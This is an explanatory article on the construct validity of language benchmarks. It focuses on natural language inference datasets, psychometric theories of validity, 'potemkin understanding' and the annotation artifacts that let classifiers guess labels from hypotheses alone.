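# Construct Validity of Language Benchmarks: Shortcuts, Form and Meaning, and Distribution Shift

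## How language benchmarks stand in for abilities

A language benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well computer systems handle language and to compare systems. Most benchmarks are named after an ability, such as reading comprehension, reasoning or language understanding. Researchers cannot observe these abilities directly, so they infer them from the share of items a system gets right, and that inference can be wrong. Psychologists faced the same problem when they tested for traits like personality, and benchmark researchers have adopted their terms. The ability is the *construct*, the observable task and its score are the *proxy*, and *construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of the construct.

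### From the ability to the claim

Several steps lie between a construct and a claim such as "model A understands language better than model B". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, separates the construct (which it calls the "phenomenon") from the task, the metric and the claim. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match, which credits an answer only if it is identical to the stored one. With the items (the particular problems in the set) and the score included, the full chain runs from construct to task, items, metric, score and claim.

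The step from task to items probably deserves the most suspicion. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines a task as a mapping from inputs to outputs, "extensionally defined through one or more datasets", which means defined by listing the cases. The system's task is then to return the stored answer for each stored item, whatever the designers had in mind. Those items are a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and the sample may be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates take without calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

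Claims based on a benchmark tend to be broader than what its items test. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) takes its title from a Sesame Street book about a museum that claims to hold everything, and argues that no finite, specific set of items can represent something as open as "language understanding". This objection applies only to broad claims. Saying that a system understands language needs far more defence than saying that it correctly labels nine in ten items of a particular kind.

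### Natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI) is a good task for following the chain because researchers have scrutinized its scores since at least 2018. The system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. For example, the premise might be "The baker closed her shop at noon because the oven had broken."

| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
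| Something had gone wrong with an oven. | Entailment | If the premise is true, this is true as well. |
| The baker phoned an electrician. | Neutral | The premise leaves it open. |
| The baker kept her shop open all day. | Contradiction | If the premise is true, this is false. |

Natural language inference (NLI) benchmarks, which ask a system to choose among three labels, are meant to test understanding. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, justify this by arguing that nearly all questions about meaning in language reduce to questions of entailment and contradiction in context. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argue that translation and question answering require other hard things besides understanding, such as retrieving facts from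 a memory. They claim that the only hard part of NLI is forming a good representation of what the sentences mean, including quantifiers, tense, belief, ambiguity and which words refer to the same thing.

This argument shows that a system which understood sentences would need little else to do well at NLI. But interpreting a high score as understanding requires the converse, that a system which does well must understand the sentences. The task's definition does not guarantee this, so whether it holds depends on the items.

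Bowman and colleagues built the first large set of items, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs. About 2,500 workers each saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

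The captions let both writer and reader assume that the two sentences describe the same scene. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other only if they are about the same boat, which readers can't tell from the sentences alone.

The result was 570,152 pairs. For about a tenth of them, four more workers each chose a label, making five votes with the author's own. A label with at least three votes became the *gold label*, the one that counts as correct. About 98% of these pairs got a gold label, though all five people agreed on only 58%.

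Williams and colleagues used this procedure for the Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI) but took the premises from ten genres of American English, including government reports, telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. For each premise, workers wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. In total, 387 workers produced 433,000 pairs.

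In both corpora, paid workers received a premise and wrote a hypothesis to fit a label chosen in advance. For example, they might be asked for a false sentence. They did this many times, so any habits they fell into became part of the corpus along with the inferences.

### Held-out accuracy

The makers of such a corpus divide it into three sets before anyone trains a system on it. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs, 10,000 development pairs and 10,000 test pairs. Researchers use the training set to adjust the system, the development set, which many papers call the validation set, to choose between versions of it, and the test set for the final measurement. In both corpora, each premise appears in only one of the three sets. Williams and colleagues released the MNLI test items without their labels, which makes it hard to tune a system to them.

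The usual metric is accuracy. For a system $f$ and $n$ test pairs $x_i$ with gold labels $y_i$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two labels agree and 0 if they differ. Random guessing gives about 33%. Always answering with the most common label gives 36.5% on the main MNLI test set.

*Held-out accuracy* is accuracy on items that were not used in training but come from the same source as the training items. Items are held out because a system can do perfectly on its training data by storing the answers. One of the simple classifiers Bowman and colleagues tried, which used words and word pairs, got 99.7% of the training sentence pairs right and 78.2% of the test pairs. Only the test score is evidence of *generalisation*, meaning performance that carries over to new cases.

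Held-out accuracy is an unbiased estimate of a system's accuracy on further items from the same source, provided the test items were drawn at random from that source and the builders did not tune the system to them. The estimate is also precise. If a system scores 90% on 10,000 items, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/10{,}000} = 0.003$, so the 95% margin is about 0.6 percentage points either way.

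But the guarantee covers only that source. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) call held-out performance a useful indicator but warn that held-out sets are often incomplete and contain the same biases as the training data. In an early example from the SNLI paper, a neural network that scored 77.6% on the SNLI test set scored 46.7% on SICK, a smaller NLI dataset with the same three labels. Bowman and colleagues suspected subtle differences in how the task was presented to the two datasets' annotators, so the drop doesn't clearly show that the network lacked the ability, but it does show that the 77.6% measured performance on SNLI rather than on NLI in general.

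As a partial safeguard, MNLI includes only five of its ten genres in the training data. It has a "matched" test set from those five genres and a "mismatched" one from the other five. The best of the first systems that Williams and colleagues tried scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched set. This small difference suggests that the system could handle premises from unfamiliar genres, but it is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar hypotheses, because the same group of workers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres under nearly the same instructions.

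### Fine-tuning and prompting

The systems tested on these benchmarks today are language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict missing or upcoming words from very large amounts of text. This first stage, pre-training, needs no human labels because the word in the text is the right answer. There are different ways to then get a pre-trained model to do NLI.

The older way is *fine-tuning*, and the standard example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google. BERT is an encoder, a network that turns a whole piece of text into vectors (lists of numbers) that represent it. During pre-training on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, the training program picked 15% of the word pieces at random, blanked out most of them, and had the network predict all the picked pieces from the words on both sides. To fine-tune BERT for MNLI, Devlin and colleagues added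 a single layer. The probabilities of the three labels are $\text{softmax}(CW^T)$, where $C$ is the network's vector for a premise and hypothesis together, $W$ is the new layer's matrix with one row per label, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. They then adjusted every parameter, old and new, in three passes over 392,000 labelled pairs. The larger version scored 86.7% on the matched test set.

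The newer way is *prompting*. A large language model continues whatever text it receives, so a tester can write the task as a prompt containing an instruction, the premise, the hypothesis and a request for a label. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, calls this zero-shot if the prompt contains no solved examples, one-shot if it contains one, and few-shot if it contains several (typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3). The model's parameters do not change in any of these settings.

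The two routes can end at almost the same number. On SNLI, *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) reports 89.1% for a small fine-tuned encoder, ELECTRA-small, and 87.9% for GPT-4o-mini with a prompt and no examples. For MNLI, the newest side-by-side figures come from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who compared a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with eight prompted models:

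| System | Preparation for the task | MNLI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | Fine-tuning on MNLI | 87.8 |
| OLMo 3 32B | Prompt only | 89.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Prompt only | 88.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Prompt only | 88.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prompt only | 81.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Prompt only | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Prompt only | 74.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | Prompt only, reasons before answering | 71.8 |
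| Muse Glimmer 30B | Prompt only | 67.2 |

RoBERTa's 87.8% on MNLI shows how well a network can learn the dataset from several hundred thousand pairs by the same writers who produced the test pairs. Much of such a score can come from fine-tuning. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026), a model with 0.8 billion parameters scored at chance (34.3%) on SNLI when prompted, and a system built on it reached 89.7% after fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues had already warned that fine-tuned models can exploit accidental regularities in a narrow training set, so their scores may exaggerate performance on the underlying task even when they match human scores.

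OLMo 3 7B reached 88.8% without any such training in the experiment. In one respect this is better evidence of a general ability, because the model could not learn the habits of MNLI's writers during the experiment. But it had already been trained on an enormous body of text, and outsiders do not know what text the hosted models in the table were trained on.

A prompted score also depends on the prompt. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five small models and found that the label of the single solved example in the prompt changed accuracy significantly for most of them. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that Llama and Mistral models did rather poorly without examples and far better with one. The OLMo 3 models in the table needed no examples. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, because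 Madaan and colleagues had the models choose an option letter, whereas Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared the probabilities of the label words.

Even the ranking in the table is doubtful as a measure of ability, since few people would conclude from it that a model with 7 billion parameters understands English better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro does. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lower partly because it favoured one label, which it gave to 52% of the MNLI pairs although the three labels are about equally common. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute Muse Glimmer's low score to the same cause. A model can lose many points this way without misreading the sentences.

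Scores near the top of the scale are also hard to interpret. In MNLI's own validation round, an individual worker's label matched the gold label 88.7% of the time, which is about where the best systems in the table stand. Madaan and colleagues reviewed 40 MNLI pairs on which the largest Llama 3.1 model had been marked wrong, and found some room for interpretation in every one. A difference of a point or two near 90% is therefore very weak evidence that one system understands more than another.

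Suppose a system scores 90% on MNLI and its developers report this as language understanding. That ability would explain the score, but there are other possible explanations. The items may contain a cue that gives away the label, called an annotation artifact. The system may have been trained on the test items or text close to them, which is called contamination. Or it may be skilled with the form of language (words and their patterns) without any grasp of what the words mean.

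## Construct validity

Annotation artifacts, contamination and skill with form are rival explanations of the same high score. Psychologists developed the theory of construct validity to decide between such explanations. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote that construct validation is involved whenever a test is interpreted as a measure of a quality that has no operational definition, which is a definition that equates the quality with a procedure. If "hunger" just means the number of hours since the last meal, a clock measures it and no validation is needed. A theorist who uses the word for a bodily need can treat the hours only as evidence, because they don't account for how much energy the animal has used.

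Construct validity applies to a particular interpretation of a score. A score of 90% on MNLI can be strong evidence that a system will label other MNLI pairs correctly but weak evidence that it understands English. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) add in *Measurement and Fairness* that construct validity is always a matter of degree, so no single check settles it.

### Reliability and the narrower kinds of validity

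Several neighbouring terms are easy to confuse with construct validity.

| Term | Requirement | Example for an NLI benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Repeated measurements give about the same result | A model's accuracy barely changes when testers reword the prompt |
| Face validity | The scores look plausible | Systems that seem better at English in use get higher scores |
| Content validity | The items fairly represent everything the construct covers | The pairs involve tense, belief and quantifiers as well as visible scenes |
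| Predictive validity | The scores predict something outside the test that the construct should affect | Systems with higher scores make fewer mistakes when summarising contracts |
| Ecological validity | The test resembles the setting in which people will rely on the result | The sentences and instructions look like those that users send |

Most psychologists now treat the four kinds of validity in the table as partial evidence for construct validity. Construct validity also requires reliability. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of an experienced New York teacher who was rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next by a statistical model of teaching quality. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the ratings could not have been measuring it well.

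But a reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a system's score is

$$s = aU + bF + e,$$

where $U$ is how well it understands sentences, $F$ is some other trait, such as how consistently it answers in the requested format, and $e$ is random error. If these vary independently across systems, then

$$\text{Var}(s) = a^2\,\text{Var}(U) + b^2\,\text{Var}(F) + \text{Var}(e).$$

Reliability is the share of this variance that does not come from $e$. Adding test items reduces the error and raises reliability, but it does not reduce $F$. If $a = 0$, a benchmark could be almost perfectly reliable without measuring understanding at all.

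Held-out accuracy is much closer to reliability than to predictive validity, even though it predicts performance on new items. For Jacobs and Wallach, predictive validity concerns properties that the measure does not already incorporate, whereas two random halves of the MNLI test set have the same writers, instructions and labels.

### A network of lawful relations

Cronbach and Meehl illustrate validation with an invented test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation.) A psychologist can use X to predict sweating without interpreting what X measures. But if the psychologist claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can answer that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students might also sweat at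 the news.

We can decide between the explanations by checking what else each one predicts. In the example, X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of the student's tenseness, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair his thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or career aims. Anxiety would produce this pattern, but ambition probably would not.

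Cronbach and Meehl called such a system of expected relations a *nomological network*. *The Nomological Network*, by Trochim, traces the term to a Greek word meaning "lawful". Some of the network's laws connect constructs to each other (threats increase anxiety), and others connect constructs to observable things (anxiety makes palms sweat). A test gains construct validity as the predicted relations appear in the data.

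In a nomological network for sentence understanding, a system with a high natural language inference (NLI) score should also be able to answer questions about the same sentences. Its accuracy should fall sharply when testers hide the premise, because most hypotheses are neither true nor false on their own. Measuring accuracy on held-out examples tests neither prediction.

A failed prediction doesn't show where the fault lies. Cronbach and Meehl note that if two tests of one construct correlate less than expected, the fault could be in either test or in the idea of the construct. The early neural network's drop in accuracy from SNLI to SICK is ambiguous for this reason.

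Machine learning borrowed the demanding standard of construct validity from psychology, where researchers often fail to meet it. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers use nomological networks to quantify construct validity, which leaves the validity of many popular measures unknown.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the general idea into a procedure. They observe that every test combines a trait with a method. A questionnaire about honesty, for example, measures honesty together with whatever affects people's answers to questionnaires. To separate the two, a researcher measures each of several traits by several methods and tabulates all the correlations.

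*Convergent* evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. *Discriminant* evidence is a lack of excessive agreement between measures of different traits. In particular, measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method.

Real tests often fail this requirement. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The ratings seem to have mostly reflected who was doing the rating. Campbell and Fiske's classic example of failed discriminant validity is a test of "social intelligence". Its subtest on recognising mental states correlated 0.47 with a vocabulary test, but only 0.23 and 0.31 with two other social intelligence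 subtests. These results give little reason to believe that social intelligence was a separate ability.

Agreement between SNLI and MNLI is weak convergent evidence, because a system that exploits the habits of crowd workers could do well on both. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a measure nobody has validated creates "a false sense of security". Better evidence would come from a task that uses a different method, such as following written instructions that require the same inferences to carry out correctly.

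Discriminant evidence is harder to get. Larger models trained on more text tend to do better on almost every benchmark, so scores for "reasoning", "knowledge" and "understanding" rise together whether or not the benchmarks measure different things. It can also be unclear what counts as method rather than trait. Campbell and Fiske admit that a response habit one tester wants to exclude may be the trait another wants to measure. For example, the ability to follow a requested answer format is a nuisance in a test of understanding, but a customer may well want to measure it.

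### Messick's two threats

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, divided the ways a test score can mislead into two kinds (1989, 1995). *Construct underrepresentation* means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores vary partly for reasons unrelated to the construct.

SNLI underrepresents sentence understanding because its premises are photo captions. Captions describe visible scenes, so they rarely require a reader to work out what somebody believes, what happened yesterday or what ought to happen. Williams and colleagues criticized SNLI for this, and MNLI partly addresses the problem by covering more genres. But MNLI still consists of short, separate pairs, so a system could get every pair right and still miss a contradiction between the first and last pages of a contract.

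Messick divided construct-irrelevant variance into irrelevant easiness and irrelevant difficulty. On an NLI benchmark, a word in the hypothesis that gives away the label makes an item too easy, and a system that uses this shortcut gets credit for an inference it never made. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's preference for one label does. It would also lower the score of a model that interprets both boat sentences correctly but labels the pair neutral because it does not apply the benchmark's convention that they describe the same boat.

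Because these errors affect scores in opposite directions, a score alone doesn't show whether it is too high or too low. Reducing one threat can also increase the other. For example, including government reports in MNLI widens its range of language but probably also favors systems that know more about government.

### What validity is a property of

Messick held that validity is a property of how people interpret and use test scores. He defined it as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions based on those scores. The same scores can therefore support one use but not another.

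Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected this in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this account, validity is a property of the test and doesn't depend on what anyone knows or concludes. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes mercury expand, and it was just as valid before physicists could explain why it worked. For Messick, by contrast, the case for reading it as a measure of temperature grew stronger as evidence accumulated.

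Suppose an insurer wants a model to decide whether customers' claims follow from their policies. Across twenty models, accuracy on an NLI benchmark correlates 0.9 with accuracy on the insurer's own cases. But suppose that both accuracies vary only because of $F$, how consistently each model answers in the requested format, and that differences in understanding don't affect the benchmark score.

Borsboom and his colleagues would have to call the benchmark invalid as a measure of understanding, however well it predicts, though it might be a valid measure of format-following. Messick would also reject the claim that higher-scoring models understand policies better, because the insurer has poor support for it. Unlike Borsboom and his colleagues, he would accept the prediction that these models will do better on the insurer's cases as a valid interpretation of the scores, because it is well supported.

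An operationalist would ask why the insurer should care. Cronbach and Meehl report two versions of this view. Spiker and McCandless proposed replacing validation with a list of what each test predicts and how strongly. Anastasi wrote that it is "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond the outcome it predicts. An employer can use a block-moving test to hire for a job that involves no block moving, as long as the test picks out good workers.

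Cronbach and Meehl reply that test users have to make predictions about situations in which nobody has measured the correlation. The insurer will face this problem as soon as its models change. Let $F$ be how well a model follows the format and $U$ how well it understands, so that the insurer's own results are $d = cF + gU$ and the benchmark scores are $s = bF + e$. When $F$ varies independently of $U$ and $e$ is pure noise, the covariance of $d$ and $s$ is $bc\,\text{Var}(F)$. Once every new model follows the format perfectly, $\text{Var}(F)$ is zero and the scores no longer predict the insurer's results, even though understanding still affects them.

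The operationalist view is right for a fixed task whose results somebody keeps checking, but most claims based on benchmarks are broader. Developers report "language understanding" so that readers will expect good performance on tasks nobody has tried. That expectation needs a reason to think that systems with high scores will also do well on those tasks. The causal account seems more useful for stating what has to be true for this to hold, and Messick's for judging how well anyone has shown it. The causal account also raises a problem for broad benchmarks, because it implies that no test can validly measure "language understanding" if that is a loose collection of skills rather than one attribute that systems have more or less of.

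### How the idea entered machine learning

Jacobs and Wallach brought these distinctions to computer science through a case in which a model did harm by predicting the wrong thing. American hospitals run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex health problems. To find the patients who need it most, many use models that predict future medical costs. But patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access. Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. They traced the problem to the use of cost as a proxy for need, which more accurate cost predictions would not have fixed.

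Jacobs and Wallach argue that computer scientists often treat a construct and its measure as the same thing and focus on out-of-sample prediction. They propose stating the assumptions that connect the two and testing them. They also separate disagreements about how to measure a construct from disagreements about what it means. Their example is fairness, but both kinds of disagreement also arise over "understanding". Two researchers may dispute a benchmark for years because one thinks understanding is the correct use of sentences and the other thinks it is something more.

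Raji and colleagues applied the argument to benchmarks in 2021, in the paper that compares benchmarks to a museum of everything. They define a benchmark as data plus a metric, "conceptualized as representing" particular tasks or abilities (quoted in *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft, 2026). Under this definition, people need only conceive of the data as representing an ability. Raji and colleagues mainly criticized ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of nine language tasks that includes MNLI, because researchers treated progress on both as progress towards general ability. Adding tasks makes such a set broader, but without a theory of which skills make up language understanding, nobody can tell whether the tasks represent it.

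Branford and Kraft describe a proposal by Wallach and colleagues (2025) that developers should settle on a precise definition of a concept before they build a test for it. An engineer may want to know whether a model's arithmetic is accurate enough for a product, while a cognitive scientist wants to compare its mathematical thinking with a person's. A single "mathematical ability" score may suit neither purpose. The advice has not become normal practice. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that a little under half had no reported validation.

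### Exams for people as tests of models

Developers still have to do this work when they borrow an exam that people already trust, such as a medical exam or an Advanced Placement (AP) exam, which American pupils take at the end of college-level courses. Borrowing an exam assumes that if it is valid for people, it is also valid for models. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, set out what that assumption requires.

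They argue that exams work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can expose the mistake. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept. An interpretation is a function $f$ that marks each piece as valid (1) or invalid (0), $f^*$ is the correct interpretation, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of items $S$ such that the only $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$ that agrees with $f^*$ on all of $S$ is $f^*$ itself. A person who marks every item in the keystone correctly has therefore understood the concept.

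Models have their own set of possible interpretations, $\mathcal{F}_l$. If this set contains an interpretation that agrees with $f^*$ on $S$ but differs elsewhere, a model can pass the exam without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend. They conclude that human exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. This condition is stronger than their argument needs, because an exam would still work if models had misunderstandings that people don't, provided its questions exposed them.

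"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" looked for potemkins by testing seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. It used a correct definition of each concept as the keystone, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to apply the concepts by classifying examples, writing new ones under constraints, and editing examples so that they did or did not fit. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in it, and then recognised that its words did not rhyme.

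The "potemkin rate" is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. It averaged 0.40 for both writing and editing. The lowest rate was 0.23, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on writing. The average for classification was 0.55, but that rate is doubled so that 1 means random guessing, so the models misclassified about 27% of the examples.

In a second, automated experiment, models wrote and answered questions related to ones they had already got right, then graded the answers. The overall potemkin rate was 0.62, again on the doubled scale, so the grades were wrong about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, since a model may also approve its own wrong answers. That claim seems too strong, because the rate also counts careless grading slips as failures to understand the concept.

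A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition is a poor keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They added correctly classified examples to the keystone and found only modest gains in how often models went on to use the concept correctly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten further questions correctly, a severe criterion that a model with a 95% chance of getting each one right would meet only 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$).

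The post also criticises the doubled scale and halves all the rates to correct for it. But according to the paper's description of the first experiment, only the classification rates were doubled, so the post's figure of 20% for writing and editing is too low. The post's more serious complaint is that nobody gave the tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues offer examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. Without a human error rate, these examples can't show that people's misunderstandings are as limited as the theory requires.

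Human data exist for a different task, ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares the rules that people and models gave. Some rules were correct for the examples but were not the ones the designers intended. These made up 122 of people's 2,334 correct rules (5%) and 158 of the models' 844 (19%). People also reach right answers using unintended rules, but less often than models, so a correct answer from a person is better evidence that the solver understood the intended idea.

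The borrowed exam needs what psychologists call *measurement invariance*, which means that a test's items measure the same thing in different groups. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues that nobody should equate models' scores with people's before testing for it. Personality questionnaires have failed such tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that when Dorner and colleagues gave three language models a questionnaire on the five main personality traits, the models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, and their answers did not form the five groups found in people. But *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a study that found high reliability and validity for a personality test in 8 of 18 models. An exam with correct answers may also transfer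 better to models than a questionnaire about a personality they may not have.

The seven models in the potemkin benchmark date from 2024 and early 2025, so its error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The gap between explaining a concept and using it has appeared since, but unevenly. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models identify what a character knows or believes with how well they use this to predict or judge behaviour. On SimpleToM, the gap ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points, and one Llama model scored 99.4% on identifying mental states and 27.5% on applying them. On another test, OpenToM, the gap was at most 8.5 points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better at the applied questions. The researchers also closed part of the gap, which suggests that some of the failures came from models not using an ability they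 had. A person who can name what someone believes usually also knows roughly what they will do, but for models this link has to be checked on each test before a good score on one skill can be taken as evidence of the other.

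## Shortcuts in language datasets

If most hypotheses containing "nobody" in an NLI dataset are contradictions, a system can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever that word appears, and it will usually be right without comparing the premise and hypothesis. Such a rule is a *shortcut*, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those of the real world.

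They illustrate this with a small neural network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with this arrangement, but its accuracy falls to random guessing when the arrangement changes, because it has learned positions rather than shapes. Both position and shape distinguish the stars from the moons in the training pictures, so the network could not have learned from them that people care about shape.

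Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the data on which they work:

| Rule for stars and moons | Training pictures | New pictures from the same source | Pictures with a new arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Memorise each training picture | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Go by position (the shortcut) | Works | Works | Fails |
| Go by shape (the intended rule) | Works | Works | Works |

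Held-out accuracy only covers the middle column of results, so it can't distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule.

A shortcut is different from an ordinary error, which is a wrong answer. A system that uses a shortcut may make very few errors on the benchmark, while a person who understands English still makes errors when tired.

Whether a rule is a shortcut or a useful heuristic depends on what people want from the system. A company that sorts film reviews can reasonably treat "amazing" as a sign of praise, because the rule will usually work on the reviews it receives. The same rule is a shortcut if researchers take the system's score as evidence that it understands reviews.

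An *annotation artifact* is a regularity in a dataset that comes from how the items were written or labelled and gives away the answer. It is a property of the dataset, so it can exist even if no system exploits it. A system can also take a shortcut where there is no artifact. For example, photographs of cows usually show grass because cows graze, and a network that has learned to identify cows by the grass will fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

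### How a cue gets into training and test items

The term "annotation artifact" comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), which examines the hypotheses that crowd workers wrote for SNLI and MNLI.

A worker who has to write many sentences quickly will look for methods that always work. To write a false sentence, the worker can add a negation or claim that the people in the photo are sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write a true sentence, the worker can make the caption vaguer, for example by replacing "dog" with "animal". For a sentence that might be true, the worker can invent a reason or a purpose. SNLI's instructions probably encouraged some of this, since their examples included "animals outdoors" for the true sentence and "to catch a stick" for the possible one. Many of the photos showed dogs,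 which is probably why "cat" became a sign of contradiction.

These habits also affected sentence length. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had 9 words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses had 7 or fewer. Some workers seem to have produced true sentences by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contained only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

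The training and test sets both came from these workers, so both contained their habits. Keeping each premise in only one set doesn't prevent this, because the cue is in the hypothesis.

Training rewards any rule that predicts the label. Suppose that 80% of the hypotheses with the word "sleeping" are contradictions. A network that has learned nothing else about these items reduces its training error by giving "contradiction" a probability of 80% whenever the word appears. Comparing the hypothesis with the premise would reduce the error further, but that requires a much more complicated rule, and the cue has already removed much of the error that would have led the network to learn it.

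### Classifiers that see only the hypothesis

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether labels can be predicted without the premises. They trained fastText, a program that classifies texts by their words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, while always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35% on either.

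In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a neural network. The MNLI figures are for the matched development set, and the others are for test sets.

| Dataset | Origin of the items | Hypothesis only (%) | Most common label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote hypotheses to fit a label | 69.0 | 34.3 |
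| MNLI | People wrote hypotheses to fit a label | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SciTail | People labelled ready-made pairs | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | People labelled ready-made pairs | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| SICK | People labelled ready-made pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| ADD-1 | People labelled ready-made pairs | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| MPE | People labelled ready-made pairs | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| SPR | A program converted another dataset | 86.6 | 65.4 |
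| FN+ | A program converted another dataset | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | A program converted another dataset | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. The relative gain was by far the largest on SNLI, which fits the explanation that workers' writing habits cause the gains. But the gain was also large on SPR, whose hypotheses no worker wrote. There, the network without premises beat the best published system that had them, which scored 80.6%.

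Some of this gain may come from knowledge of the world rather than artifacts. One SPR hypothesis reads "The judge was aware of the dismissing", and anyone who knows what judges do would guess that it is true. Poliak and colleagues accept that such knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language, though relying on it alone isn't in the spirit of inference from a premise. The association between "sleeping" and contradiction in SNLI, however, comes from how the dataset's workers wrote hypotheses.

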